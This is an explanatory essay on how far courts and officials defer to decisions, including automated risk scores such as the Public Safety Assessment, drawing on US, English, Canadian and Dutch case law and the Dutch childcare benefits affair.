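# How far to defer to automated decisions: stakes, the cost of error and partiality

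## What is deference, and what is a scoring system?

In law, deference means giving weight to a decision because of who made it, beyond the force of its reasons. An appeal court defers when it upholds a trial judge's finding that it might not have made itself, and courts often treat government agencies' decisions in the same way. Deference saves the court work and lets it draw on knowledge it lacks. It can also change who wins, because a person who loses before an agency may lose again in a court that would have ruled for them if it had considered the case afresh. How readily courts defer can depend on what the person stands to lose, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the first decision-maker is biased towards one result.

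Officials now face a similar choice about software. A judge, a benefits caseworker or a loan officer may be given a number that a program has computed about a person, and must decide how much weight to give it. Whether they should weigh such numbers the way courts weigh other people's decisions is a newer and less settled question.

A detention hearing raises both problems. Police have arrested a man for burglary. The law presumes him innocent, and a judge must decide whether he goes home until his trial or waits in jail. He has another charge pending, an earlier conviction, and two missed hearings in the past two years. The judge's papers include a score of 5, on a scale from 1 to 6, for the risk that he will not return to court. She has to decide how much weight to give that score. If she detains him and he appeals, a higher court has to decide how far to defer to her decision.

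### Degrees of deference

A decision-maker defers when it follows someone else's determination even though it might have reached a different one alone. Dotan, in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, gives the example of a city council whose expert committee has picked the site for a new park. The council members defer if they would have preferred another site but adopt this one because experts chose it. If the committee's report convinces them, they are agreeing rather than deferring, because the committee's standing did not affect their decision. Deference also differs from obedience, because a body that defers can always refuse and usually outranks the body it defers to. A lower court, by contrast, must follow a higher court's precedent.

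Dotan also distinguishes deferring after reviewing a decision from deferring without reviewing it. A school principal may read her assistant's plan for a chemistry lab and approve it even though she would have done it quite differently. She has then weighed her reasons for trusting him against her objections to the plan. Or she may approve it unread because she has no time or knows nothing about chemistry labs, in which case her trust keeps her from forming any objections. A judge who detains the man because of the 5, without asking what went into it, defers in this second way.

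Masur and Ouellette's *Deference Mistakes* uses "deference" more broadly, for any influence of a first decision on a second decision-maker who would otherwise examine the issue afresh. Deference in this sense comes in degrees, and in American courts the degree is set by the standard of review, the legal test for how far a court defers. A court that doesn't defer at all decides the issue afresh, or de novo, as appeal courts almost always do on pure questions of law. The next degree of deference is to give the earlier decision persuasive weight. The Supreme Court did this in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), calling an agency's rulings "a body of experience and informed judgment" that did not control the courts (quoted in Ballotpedia). The weight of such a ruling depends partly on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter.

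Under more deferential tests, the court asks only whether the decision was reasonable. Masur and Ouellette list several such tests: "clear error" for a trial judge's findings of fact in civil cases, "substantial evidence" for certain findings by agencies, and "abuse of discretion" for many rulings on procedure and evidence. Some judges apply these tests so leniently that they accept almost everything. One federal appeals court has said that a finding is clearly erroneous only if it strikes the court as wrong "with the force of a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish".

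The best-known American rule of this kind was *Chevron* (1984), under which federal courts accepted any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* on June 28, 2024, and federal courts may no longer defer on that ground, according to Ballotpedia's *Arguments in favor of judicial deference*. Much of the scholarship on deference, including Dotan's article, predates that ruling and treats *Chevron* as current law, but the definitions still apply.

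How much the formal degree of deference matters in practice is disputed. Masur and Ouellette quote a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, who thought that the standard of review "more often than not determines the outcome". Stiglitz (2026) studied the results of agency litigation and found no consistent association between the deference regime in force and agencies' success in court. Win rates measure deference only roughly, since a court that upholds an agency may simply agree with it, and Dotan criticises earlier studies for counting every win for an agency as deference. Even so, Stiglitz's result is a good reason not to assume that a new formal standard changes what courts do.

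### Why defer at all?

Lawson, in *Court Deference to Agencies*, gives four reasons why a court might defer. A higher authority may have ordered it to. The earlier decision may be good evidence of the right answer. Deciding every question from scratch would swamp the court. Or the judges may simply prefer one of the parties, which Lawson regards as a real problem. Horwitz, in *Three Faces of Deference*, groups the grounds for deference into legal authority and knowledge. On either ground, Horwitz says, an institution has a duty to ask for deference only where it has exercised its authority or knowledge fully and fairly.

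Knowledge can mean expertise or first-hand access to the evidence. *A Theory of Judicial Deference* (Baker and Kornhauser, 2015) models the second kind with a contract dispute. The appeal court can read the contract, but only the trial judge heard the witnesses. If the contract is unclear, the case depends on the testimony, and the appeal court does better to let the ruling stand even if it suspects the trial judge of giving testimony too much weight. If the contract is fairly clear and the judge ruled against it, her view of the witnesses is less useful to the appeal court and her bias is a greater risk.

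At the detention hearing, some of these grounds favor deferring to the score and others favor relying on the judge. The makers of the score drew on far more cases than any judge will ever hear, and reading a number takes almost no effort. But the judge is in the room and can ask the man why he missed his two hearings, and the score takes no account of his answer.

### The judge and the court above her

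Reliance means letting a score or recommendation change one's decision. It is the counterpart of deference when the source is a machine. If the judge would have released the man but detains him on seeing the 5, she has relied on the score. The appeal court, by contrast, reviews the judge's decision. If its standard is deferential, it asks whether a reasonable judge could have ordered detention on this evidence.

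The appeal court's deference makes sense only if the trial judge weighed the case herself. If she followed the score because she took it to be scientific, and the appeal court upheld her because trial judges know their cases, then nobody has decided on the merits whether the man should be in jail.

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes the same gap opening across American government. Courts defer to agencies largely for their expertise, while agencies are turning to "systems in which they hold no expertise". In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and had a company build an algorithm to do it instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and officials later admitted that they did not know how the system worked. A federal court barred the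 agency from using it. The double deference was avoided only because somebody sued and the court did not take the agency's expertise for granted.

People also misread court rulings that uphold a decision. Masur and Ouellette show judges and officials citing deferential rulings as if they had settled the underlying question. In their patent example, a court that refuses to strike down a granted patent has found only that the challenger lacked clear and convincing evidence, yet the patent office has relied on such rulings to grant new patents. A ruling that a judge acted reasonably in consulting a risk score could be misused in the same way, since it does not establish that the score is accurate.

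### How people make a score

A scoring system is software that turns facts about a case into a number, a category or a recommendation, and people make choices at every stage of that process. The one at the hearing follows the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA, which is free, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) supports courts that adopt the tool. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA estimates how likely a person released before trial is to fail to appear in court, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for a violent offence.

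The PSA's makers first had to choose what to predict. APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines failure to appear as missing a pretrial hearing where the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A man who fled the state and a man who mixed up the date both count if the court issued warrants for them.

Researchers then analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to find the facts that best predicted each outcome. The records can show only how people behaved after release, so they don't show which of the people judges kept in jail would have come back to court.

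To score the risk of failure to appear, the PSA uses four facts: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and older missed hearings. Each carries points according to how strongly it is associated with failure to appear, and a published table converts the total to the scale of 1 to 6. The developers also chose what to leave out, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) says that the tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography.

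The resulting number is a rank, not a probability. A 5 means higher risk than a 4, but the judge cannot tell from it how many people out of a hundred with that score fail to return. The steps between scores may also be unequal. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025), which covers arrests from 2016 to 2020, found weak evidence that one-step rises on the failure-to-appear scale did not correspond to similar-sized increases in actual failure rates.

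Last, someone has to connect the score to an action. A threshold is the score above which a system recommends a particular step or an official takes it. The PSA doesn't set thresholds. APPR stresses that the assessment does not recommend release or detention, and leaves each locality to write a "Release Conditions Matrix" that matches scores to conditions of release. A sample matrix from Fresno County pairs low scores with release on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return. Skog and Lacoe report in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney were among those who wrote the framework that turns the score into a recommendation there. The prosecuting office therefore helped decide what a given score should lead to.

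In the running example, the county's policy recommends detention for any score above 4. That goes further than APPR's matrix, which concerns people the judge releases. The judge can still reject the recommendation, and she can consider other evidence, such as the man's job, his family and his lawyer's arguments. But she may not do so, because people tend to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

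The PSA is about as simple as scoring systems get, and anyone can check its sums by hand. Large language models are at the other extreme. These programs learn from huge quantities of text and can read a case file and write a recommendation in prose, but nobody can check their calculations by hand. A system's complexity doesn't determine how much it influences a decision, though. A point table can settle a case if officials follow it blindly, while they may use a language model only to translate a letter.

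Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, use unemployment insurance as an example and rank uses of AI on a nine-step scale by their probable influence on the outcome. Routine filing and text recognition, which the US Postal Service has used since 1965, are near the bottom. Programs that summarise documents or check draft decisions for errors rank higher, followed by fraud flags, preliminary decisions for a human to review and, at the top, full adjudication by machine. They argue that scrutiny should rise with the system's autonomy. A program that flags fraud or makes preliminary decisions is a scoring system in the sense used here, but plain text recognition is not.

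### Errors, stakes and partiality

A false positive is acting against someone when one should not have, and a false negative is failing to act when one should have. The court makes a false positive if it jails the man although he would have returned to court, and a false negative if it releases him and he does not return. The court learns of every false negative but almost never of a false positive, because a man in jail cannot show that he would have returned.

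Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the county recommended detention for every score above 3, and judges followed the recommendation, fewer people would miss their hearings but more would be jailed unnecessarily. No threshold removes both errors unless the score perfectly separates people who would miss their hearings from those who would attend. Making decisions without software doesn't remove both errors either. Martin and colleagues note that in nearly half of the refusals of US food assistance in 2022, a human decision-maker had made the wrong decision or the agency had failed to give proper notice.

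"Stakes" means the interest that the affected person may lose, the harm from each kind of mistake, and how reversible the mistake is. For the man at the hearing, the interest is his liberty and perhaps his job. A false positive puts him in jail for weeks or months. A false negative delays the court and makes the police search for him, and it may leave a victim waiting a long time. The court can reschedule a missed hearing, but it cannot give back time in jail. In other settings, a mistake can be serious but partly reversible. An agency can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but it cannot undo the hours that Arkansas residents went without food or medicine.

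Partiality is a tilt towards one outcome or group that the merits of the case do not explain. One kind is an interest in the result. An insurer that pays claims from its own funds, for example, saves money whenever it refuses one. Lawyers call this a structural conflict of interest, and it exists even if it never affects the insurer's decisions. The people who order software may have a financial interest in its results, although the software itself has none. The Arkansas agency, for instance, hoped that its algorithm would cut costs.

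The other kind is group bias, meaning systematically different errors for different groups. Leaving race out of the formula does not rule it out. APPR says that the PSA predicts well across all racial and ethnic groups. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that race affected how the failure-to-appear score related to people's later behavior, but concluded that the differences did not lead to disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group. In four Arizona counties, *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?* found that a defendant's race or ethnicity affected the score itself and most of the factors behind it. This does not by itself show group bias in this sense, because two groups can have different average scores even when the score is wrong equally often for each.

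## Do courts defer less when more is at stake?

Judges in several countries have said that they examine a government decision more closely when it threatens someone's life, liberty or home. They do not always do so, and in the United States the ordinary rules for reviewing agencies do not vary with what the person stands to lose. The stakes matter most clearly when courts decide what kind of hearing people must get before officials take something away from them.

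### The hearing before the decision

George Eldridge began receiving federal disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, the benefits stopped, and he sued, arguing that the constitutional guarantee of due process entitled him to an evidentiary hearing before the payments ended. He had a good precedent in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), where the Supreme Court had required a hearing close to a trial before officials could cut off welfare.

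In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell wrote the opinion that rejected his claim. It contains the test that American courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They consider:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much further safeguards would probably help;
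- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that further safeguards would cost.

Read as arithmetic, the test requires an extra safeguard when the number of mistakes it would prevent, multiplied by the harm from each, outweighs its cost. Powell did not do this calculation. He began with what Eldridge stood to lose. Someone who won on appeal would receive all the missing payments, so the loss was income during the wait, which Powell admitted could last more than a year. A wait like that could leave a welfare recipient with nothing to live on. Disability benefits, however, do not depend on need, and Powell thought that a disabled worker would often have other income or could turn to other public aid. This looks optimistic given figures he cites in a footnote, which show that the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in cash, stocks and bonds in 1965.

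On the risk of error, Powell reasoned that disability cases usually turn on doctors' written reports, while welfare cases often turn on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge could also send a representative to read his file and could answer the agency's tentative finding before it became final. As for cost, nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and Powell feared that the money might come from other, deserving recipients.

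Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the majority's estimate of the loss speculative. He pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had slept in one bed with their children. A test that weighs stakes can give different results depending on whether the judge considers the typical recipient, as Powell did, or the actual one, as Brennan did.

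The parties also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes, although both counted reversals in the same appeals system. Of the recipients who lost at the first internal review, called reconsideration, and then appealed further, 58.6% won. That figure covers only people who thought their case worth pursuing. Counting reconsideration, 12.2% of all the agency's denials were reversed. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which typically took two months. Leaving them out because the wait was short lowers the rate to 3.3%.

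Strictly, none of these is an error rate. Recipients could add evidence on appeal, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved fresh medical examinations, so a reversal might reflect the new evidence rather than a mistake in the original decision. The two lower figures can also understate error, because they count everyone who gave up as correctly judged. Powell called the statistics relevant but "not controlling". Which cases to count depends on the purpose. A person deciding how far to trust a refusal that the recipient is still fighting should look at something like the 58.6%, while 12.2% is closer to what a manager of the whole programme needs.

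Powell also deferred to the agency on one issue but not on another. Eldridge had skipped the agency's internal appeals, which would normally have kept him out of court. Powell let him sue anyway, because a claimant's interest in a prompt answer can be so great that "deference to the agency's judgment is inappropriate". On the main issue, however, he gave "substantial weight" to the programme officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair.

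Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that Powell's test concentrates on technique and neglects values. If a paper procedure were as accurate as a hearing and cheaper, the test would give no reason to hold the hearing. Yet people may care about telling their story to the person who decides, and may feel that an official who never has to face them is treating them as a file. Mashaw wanted courts to ask first which values due process serves, including dignity, and then choose procedures.

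Part of the reply is in Powell's opinion, which treats notice of the case and a chance to answer it as the essence of due process. *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, by Lawson, Ferguson and Montero, goes further and defends the framework as a "lingua franca", a common language in which lawyers can argue about fairness, including dignity. This answers the charge of false precision, but not Mashaw's complaint that a judge cannot learn from the framework how much participation is worth when it costs money and changes few results.

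The balance can shift as the facts change. The Court in *Mathews* assumed a procedure in which doctors examined the person and a team read the reports. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that welfare agencies have since begun to cut off benefits based on automated eligibility decisions that recipients find hard to challenge. It suggests that courts may need to weigh the three factors again.

### England: anxious scrutiny

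A court reviewing an official decision must settle how closely to examine it. English courts long used a single, very lenient test, from a 1947 case about whether a town could keep children out of cinemas on Sundays. They would strike down a decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it.

That test looked inadequate when a mistake could kill someone. In *Bugdaycay* (1987) the Home Secretary wanted to return a Ugandan refugee, Musisi, to Kenya, from which he had travelled to Britain. There was evidence that Kenya had handed other Ugandan refugees back to Uganda. Lord Bridge said that when a decision may put a person's life at risk, the basis of the decision calls for "the most anxious scrutiny". The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the decision because the Home Secretary had not taken proper account of what Kenya had done. The judges looked much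 more closely at how he had reached his conclusion, but they did not decide for themselves whether Musisi would be safe in Kenya.

In *Smith* (1996), the Court of Appeal extended the idea to other rights. The armed forces had discharged four people for being gay. The court accepted that the more a decision interferes with human rights, the more justification it needs, but it upheld the ban on gay people serving. Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the ban violated the right to private life. It also found that the English test set the threshold for intervening so high that the judges could not properly ask whether the interference was justified. *Smith* is a reason not to take judges' descriptions of their own scrutiny at face value, because the court said it was applying closer review but still accepted a weak justification.

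By then Parliament had passed the Human Rights Act 1998, which in practice brought a stricter test, proportionality, into cases about the rights it protects. Under that test, a measure must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and strike a fair balance. The Supreme Court has since made the general test more flexible. In *Kennedy* (2014), a journalist's claim for a charity regulator's papers, Lord Mance wrote that the courts no longer apply one rigid standard of irrationality in every context. In *Pham* (2015), the Home Secretary had removed the citizenship of a Vietnamese-born man whom she suspected of involvement in terrorism. Lord Sumption said that the range of decisions a court will accept as rational depends on how important the right is, how severe the interference is and how competent the court is to reassess the decision.

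His remarks did not settle the case, which depended on whether the man would become stateless, but they describe English law fairly well. High stakes narrow the range of decisions a court will accept, and official expertise or secret information can widen it.

### Canada: reasons that reflect the stakes

Canadian judges require officials to explain a decision better when more is at stake. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies posing as Canadians. He learned who they were at 16, when the FBI arrested them. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception to citizenship by birth for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the exception covered only the children of people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, which his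 parents never had. All nine judges found the Registrar's decision unreasonable, and Policy Options notes that she had not considered how harsh it would be for him.

The majority simplified how Canadian courts choose a standard of review. Courts had been weighing features of each case, but now they presume that the standard is reasonableness and depart from it only in limited situations, such as constitutional questions or where the legislature has provided for an appeal to a court. The stakes therefore affect what an official must do to meet the standard, but not which standard applies. The majority wrote in paragraph 133 that when a decision severely affects someone's rights and interests, "the reasons provided to that individual must reflect the stakes". If the consequences are particularly harsh, such as a threat to someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the decision-maker must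 explain why the decision best reflects what the legislature intended. Failing to grapple with such consequences may be enough to make a decision unreasonable (paragraph 134). The majority based this duty on the extraordinary power that many officials hold over vulnerable people (paragraph 135).

Sossin, in *The Impact of Vavilov*, describes a decision's effect on the person as an important new factor in this kind of review. Pfiffer, in *Process, Substance, and Judicial Review's (A)symmetry*, observes that courts openly discuss people's rights when they review procedure, but usually describe their review of the decision itself as enforcing legislative intent. Pfiffer argues that after *Vavilov* both kinds of review protect the same person, who has a right to a justification according to law.

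The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule in *Pepa v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025). An immigration tribunal had decided that Ms. Pepa could not appeal against her removal because her visa had expired before officials ordered her to leave. Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025) explains that, on this reading, people could lose the right to appeal simply because their case took a long time. Removal would have separated Ms. Pepa from her family and barred her from Canada for five years. The majority, quoted in CILA's *Pepa a toolkit on statutory interpretation*, found these consequences severe, though less so than criminal punishment, and held that the tribunal had not considered them enough. Two of the nine judges would have upheld the tribunal's decision. The majority also faulted the tribunal for ignoring basic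 steps in reading a statute, so it is hard to tell how much the stakes affected the result.

If the Canadian requirement applied at the detention hearing, the judge would have to explain why jail was justified for this man, given what he would lose, and citing the score of 5 would not be enough.

### The Netherlands: the childcare benefits affair

Dutch courts came to a similar rule after deferring for years to officials who were ruining thousands of families. The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It pays in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and reclaims any money they were not entitled to. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves, and for years the authority treated those who could not prove they had paid their full share as entitled to nothing. A gap of a few hundred euros in the paperwork could lead to a demand for the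 entire allowance, and demands often reached tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused many of these parents a normal repayment plan because it had labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

Enforcement became stricter in 2013, after news reports that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently. The authority set up a team to pursue childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and the team stopped payments to the parents who used them, whether or not it had evidence against each family. In the best-known case, it cut off about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman condemned their treatment in 2017.

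The authority also introduced a risk classification model in 2013. The model scored each application's risk of containing errors, based on patterns in earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials did not learn why an application had scored highly.

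The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had searched by nationality when looking for organised fraud and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without good reason. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The model influenced which families were scrutinised, but it was officials, applying what they took to be the law, who imposed ruinous debts over missing receipts. Removing group bias from the model would have spread this treatment more evenly without making it less harsh.

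Parents who went to court mostly lost. For years the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, agreed with the tax authority that the law required parents to repay the full amount and left no room to consider whether this was proportionate. Most district courts did the same. On October 23, 2019, the Division reversed its position and held that the authority could pay parents in proportion to the costs they had proved. The relevant legislation had not changed, so the judges had been free to reject the harsh reading they had deferred to.

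A parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed ministers, officials and parliament itself, and found that the administrative courts had also failed to protect people. The government resigned in January 2021. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 families were affected, but later counts are higher. In November 2021 the Division published a study of its own rulings, which concluded that it had kept to the strict line for too long, and its president apologised.

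The Division then changed its general approach to review in its *Harderwijk* ruling of February 2, 2022, which concerned a mayor's order to close a home because of drugs. It dropped the test Dutch courts had usually applied, which asked only whether an official had balanced the interests so badly that no reasonable person could have done so. Courts may now consider whether a measure is suitable, necessary and balanced. How closely they examine this depends on the weight of the interests, the seriousness of the consequences and how far the decision infringes fundamental rights. This is the most explicit link between stakes and deference in any of the countries discussed here.

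*Harderwijk* mainly helps where the law gives officials a choice. The Dutch constitution bars courts from reviewing whether an act of parliament is constitutional, so a clear statutory command leaves them much less room. In the benefits cases, the judges mistakenly believed they faced such a command. A court that makes the same mistake today might not weigh the interests at all.

### The United States: review by type of question

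How far American courts defer to agencies depends more on the kind of question than on what the person may lose. Courts have mostly deferred on facts, and until 2024 they also deferred on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. Sohoni (2013), in *Agency Adjudication and Judicial Nondelegation*, observes that judges adjust their deference for structural reasons, such as an effect on the powers of the states, but not for an agency's effect on individual rights. Her main example is *FCC v. Fox* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the risk of restricting speech did not justify stricter review of a broadcasting rule, and that whether the rule violated the Constitution was a separate question.

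Sohoni thinks this is a mistake. She argues that the rules of review grew up around benefits cases, which are too numerous for courts to check every result, and that judges then applied them to the much rarer cases about private rights, the traditional rights to life, liberty and property. She would have courts examine those rarer cases more closely. But her distinction does not always match the stakes. Because a civil fine involves a private right and a disability benefit does not, a company contesting a modest fine would get closer review than Eldridge did when he lost his house.

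Older doctrines protect liberty when a statute is unclear. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Secretary of State refused a passport to the painter Rockwell Kent because of his alleged Communist ties. The Supreme Court said it would read narrowly any power that curtails a citizen's freedom to travel, and found that Congress had not given the Secretary the power to refuse a passport for that reason. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Sohoni quotes Justice Scalia's remark in a 1990 case that the Court had never thought prosecutors' readings of criminal statutes deserved deference.

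The major questions doctrine also makes courts less willing to accept an agency's claim of power, but here the stakes are a decision's importance to the country. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could make certain decisions of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine can even work against individuals, as in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), where the Court used it to help strike down a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt.

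*Loper Bright* (2024) then ended *Chevron* deference, which rested on the theory that Congress had meant to let the agency choose between readings of a statute (Hickman and Nielson 2021). The challengers were herring fishermen who objected to paying for government observers on their boats. The Court told judges to use their independent judgment about what a statute means. Judges must still respect any discretion Congress has given an agency, but they decide where that discretion ends.

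Courts still give agencies *Skidmore* respect, which depends on the agency's thoroughness, reasoning and consistency. The Court singled out interpretations that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has kept ever since. None of this depends on the stakes, so a court reads the statute afresh whether the case concerns a person's deportation or a fishing company's fees.

American courts have come closer to the Canadian approach when officials withdraw something people rely on heavily. In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end a programme protecting about 700,000 immigrants who had come to the country as children, partly because officials had not considered how much people relied on it. *Turning Square Corners* (2025) links the ruling to a rise in heightened scrutiny in the lower courts. Here too, the court demanded an explanation because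 the stakes were high, but it left the final choice to officials, who could have tried again with better reasons.

### Liberty at stake, and courts still defer

Some of the most deferential rulings in American law concern people who are locked up. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), children whose parents or guardians had committed them to Georgia's mental hospitals argued that they were entitled to a formal hearing. The Supreme Court applied the *Mathews* test, agreed that a child has a substantial interest in liberty, and held that an independent examination by a staff doctor was enough. It thought that a judge would be no better than a doctor at deciding whether a child needed hospital care, and that a courtroom contest between parent and child could itself do harm. If the Court overestimated how reliably doctors decide, the interest and the risk of error were both high, and the test should have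 favored the children.

*Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982) concerned a man with a profound intellectual disability in a Pennsylvania institution. He had suffered at least 63 injuries there, and staff had tied him down for long periods. The Court recognised that he had a constitutional right to safety and to freedom from unreasonable restraint, but even with these interests at stake, it largely left professionals to decide what that right required. It told judges to presume that a qualified professional's decision about his treatment was valid, and to find a violation only if the decision departed substantially from accepted professional standards.

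National security has a similar effect, and it adds the problem of secret evidence. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of Latif, a Yemeni man whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay for almost ten years. The main evidence against him was an intelligence report. Although the court had little means of checking the report, the majority told the trial judge to presume that officials had recorded Latif's words accurately, unless Latif could rebut this. A dissenting judge objected that the report came from a hurried and secretive process in which errors were likely.

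British judges have also held back in this area, despite *Pham*. Shamima Begum left London at 15 to join Islamic State in Syria, and the Home Secretary later removed her citizenship. The Court of Appeal ruled that she must be allowed to return to challenge the decision, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in 2021. It held that the appeal judges had wrongly put their own assessment of the danger ahead of the minister's. Likewise, after *Kent*, the American Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing secret agents (*Haig v. Agee*, 1981). Judges in these cases could point to high stakes for the public as well as for the person. A rule of closer scrutiny for serious decisions gives little guidance when a mistake in either direction could lead to deaths.

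The asylum ruling *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, of March 4, 2026, is harder to explain this way. Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman was pursuing him in El Salvador. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter, the immigration judge believed him but decided that what he described did not amount to persecution, which the law requires for asylum, and ordered the family's removal. The appeal court upheld the order. It considered, according to *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, that the death threats had not been menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering, and that he had managed to move elsewhere in the country.

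The Supreme Court settled how closely appeal courts should examine an agency's conclusion about persecution in an asylum case. Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access*, counts six federal appeal courts that had decided the issue afresh and five that had deferred to the agency. Justice Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, sided with the five. Quarles' *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations* explains that the deferential standard covers the agency's application of the legal definition of persecution as well as its findings of fact. The agency's conclusion stands unless "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary".

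Those words come from the immigration statute, and *Building A Persecution Case After Justices' Asylum Ruling* (Lai, Farzaneh and Farzaneh, 2026) identifies the provision on which the ruling rests. The Court had used much the same test in a 1992 asylum case, and Congress put it into the statute four years later. Nobody disputed the testimony, so the usual practical reason for deferring to a first judge, that she saw the witnesses, gives little support here. The disagreement was about whether those threats met a legal definition, which an appeal court can judge from the papers as well as the first judge can.

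In both this case and *Bugdaycay*, a man said that the government's decision might get him killed. The House of Lords said this called for the most anxious scrutiny, but the US Supreme Court applied one of the most deferential tests in American law because it understood Congress to have required it. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) criticises the Supreme Court's ruling and describes it as a forerunner of three decisions, in the last full week of the same term, that gave the executive extraordinary deference on immigration.

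### How regular is the link?

When courts decide what procedure someone should get, they fairly consistently defer less as the stakes rise. American judges must consider the private interest whenever they apply *Mathews*, and they demand stronger proof before the state may lock someone up. Canadian courts require more procedural protection as the potential harm grows. Once officials have decided, the link between stakes and deference is much less consistent. Dutch, English and Canadian courts recognise it in principle, but *Smith* and the benefits affair show that people may get little protection even when judges can see what they stand to lose. American courts do not recognise it as a general rule.

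Statutes most directly prevent courts from deferring less when more is at stake, because a court that accepts a legislature's right to set the standard of review cannot apply a stricter one in a sympathetic case. The Dutch experience is a reason to check first whether the statute really leaves no choice. Expertise is a better reason to defer, provided the expert used it. The deference in *Parham* makes sense if the doctor examined the child carefully and much less sense if he just signed a form. Secrecy is the weakest reason because, although it may leave judges with no practical alternative to trusting officials, it is not evidence that the officials are right.

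Even in the running example, the standard of review on appeal would depend on where the case was heard. Federal appeal courts in the United States disagree about how to review orders to detain people before trial, although the statute and the loss of liberty are the same. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, makes an independent determination, while the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, asks only whether the lower court proceedings support the order.

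## Do courts defer less to a decision-maker who may be partial?

When a decision-maker has a conflict of interest, courts often let them keep the decision but defer to it less. If the conflict is stronger, courts disqualify the decision-maker, which means removing them or cancelling the decision, however sound it looks. For example, if the county paid the judge at the detention hearing a fee for each person she jailed, instead of a fixed salary, an appeal court would set her order aside without asking whether it was reasonable, because she should never have heard the case.

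American courts usually disqualify judges, and officials acting as judges, who have a direct stake in the result. Courts instead defer less to the decision-maker when replacing it would be impractical, as with the insurers that handle employees' benefit claims, or impossible, as with a state legislature. The reduction in deference is often small, and judges sometimes say they are deferring less without visibly doing so.

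### Disqualification: from a $12 fee to a $3 million campaign

During Prohibition, the mayors of Ohio villages tried people accused of liquor offences. The mayor of North College Hill fined Ed Tumey $100 for possessing alcohol and kept $12 in costs, which he would not have received for an acquittal. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because Tumey was entitled to an impartial judge, even though the evidence against him seemed clear and $100 was the lowest fine available. The Court found it enough that such a fee might tempt an average person in the mayor's position, and did not ask whether the $12 had actually swayed him.

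A judge can be disqualified even when the money goes to his town rather than to him. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), another Ohio mayor had fined a driver named Ward for two traffic offences. The fines went to the village, and the mayor, who was responsible for its finances, raised more than a third of its revenue in his court. The village argued that Ward could still have an entirely new trial before a county judge, who would owe the mayor no deference. The Supreme Court held that Ward was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial. Disqualification therefore does more than reduce deference to a partial judge's decision, because it also protects people who cannot afford to appeal or who give up.

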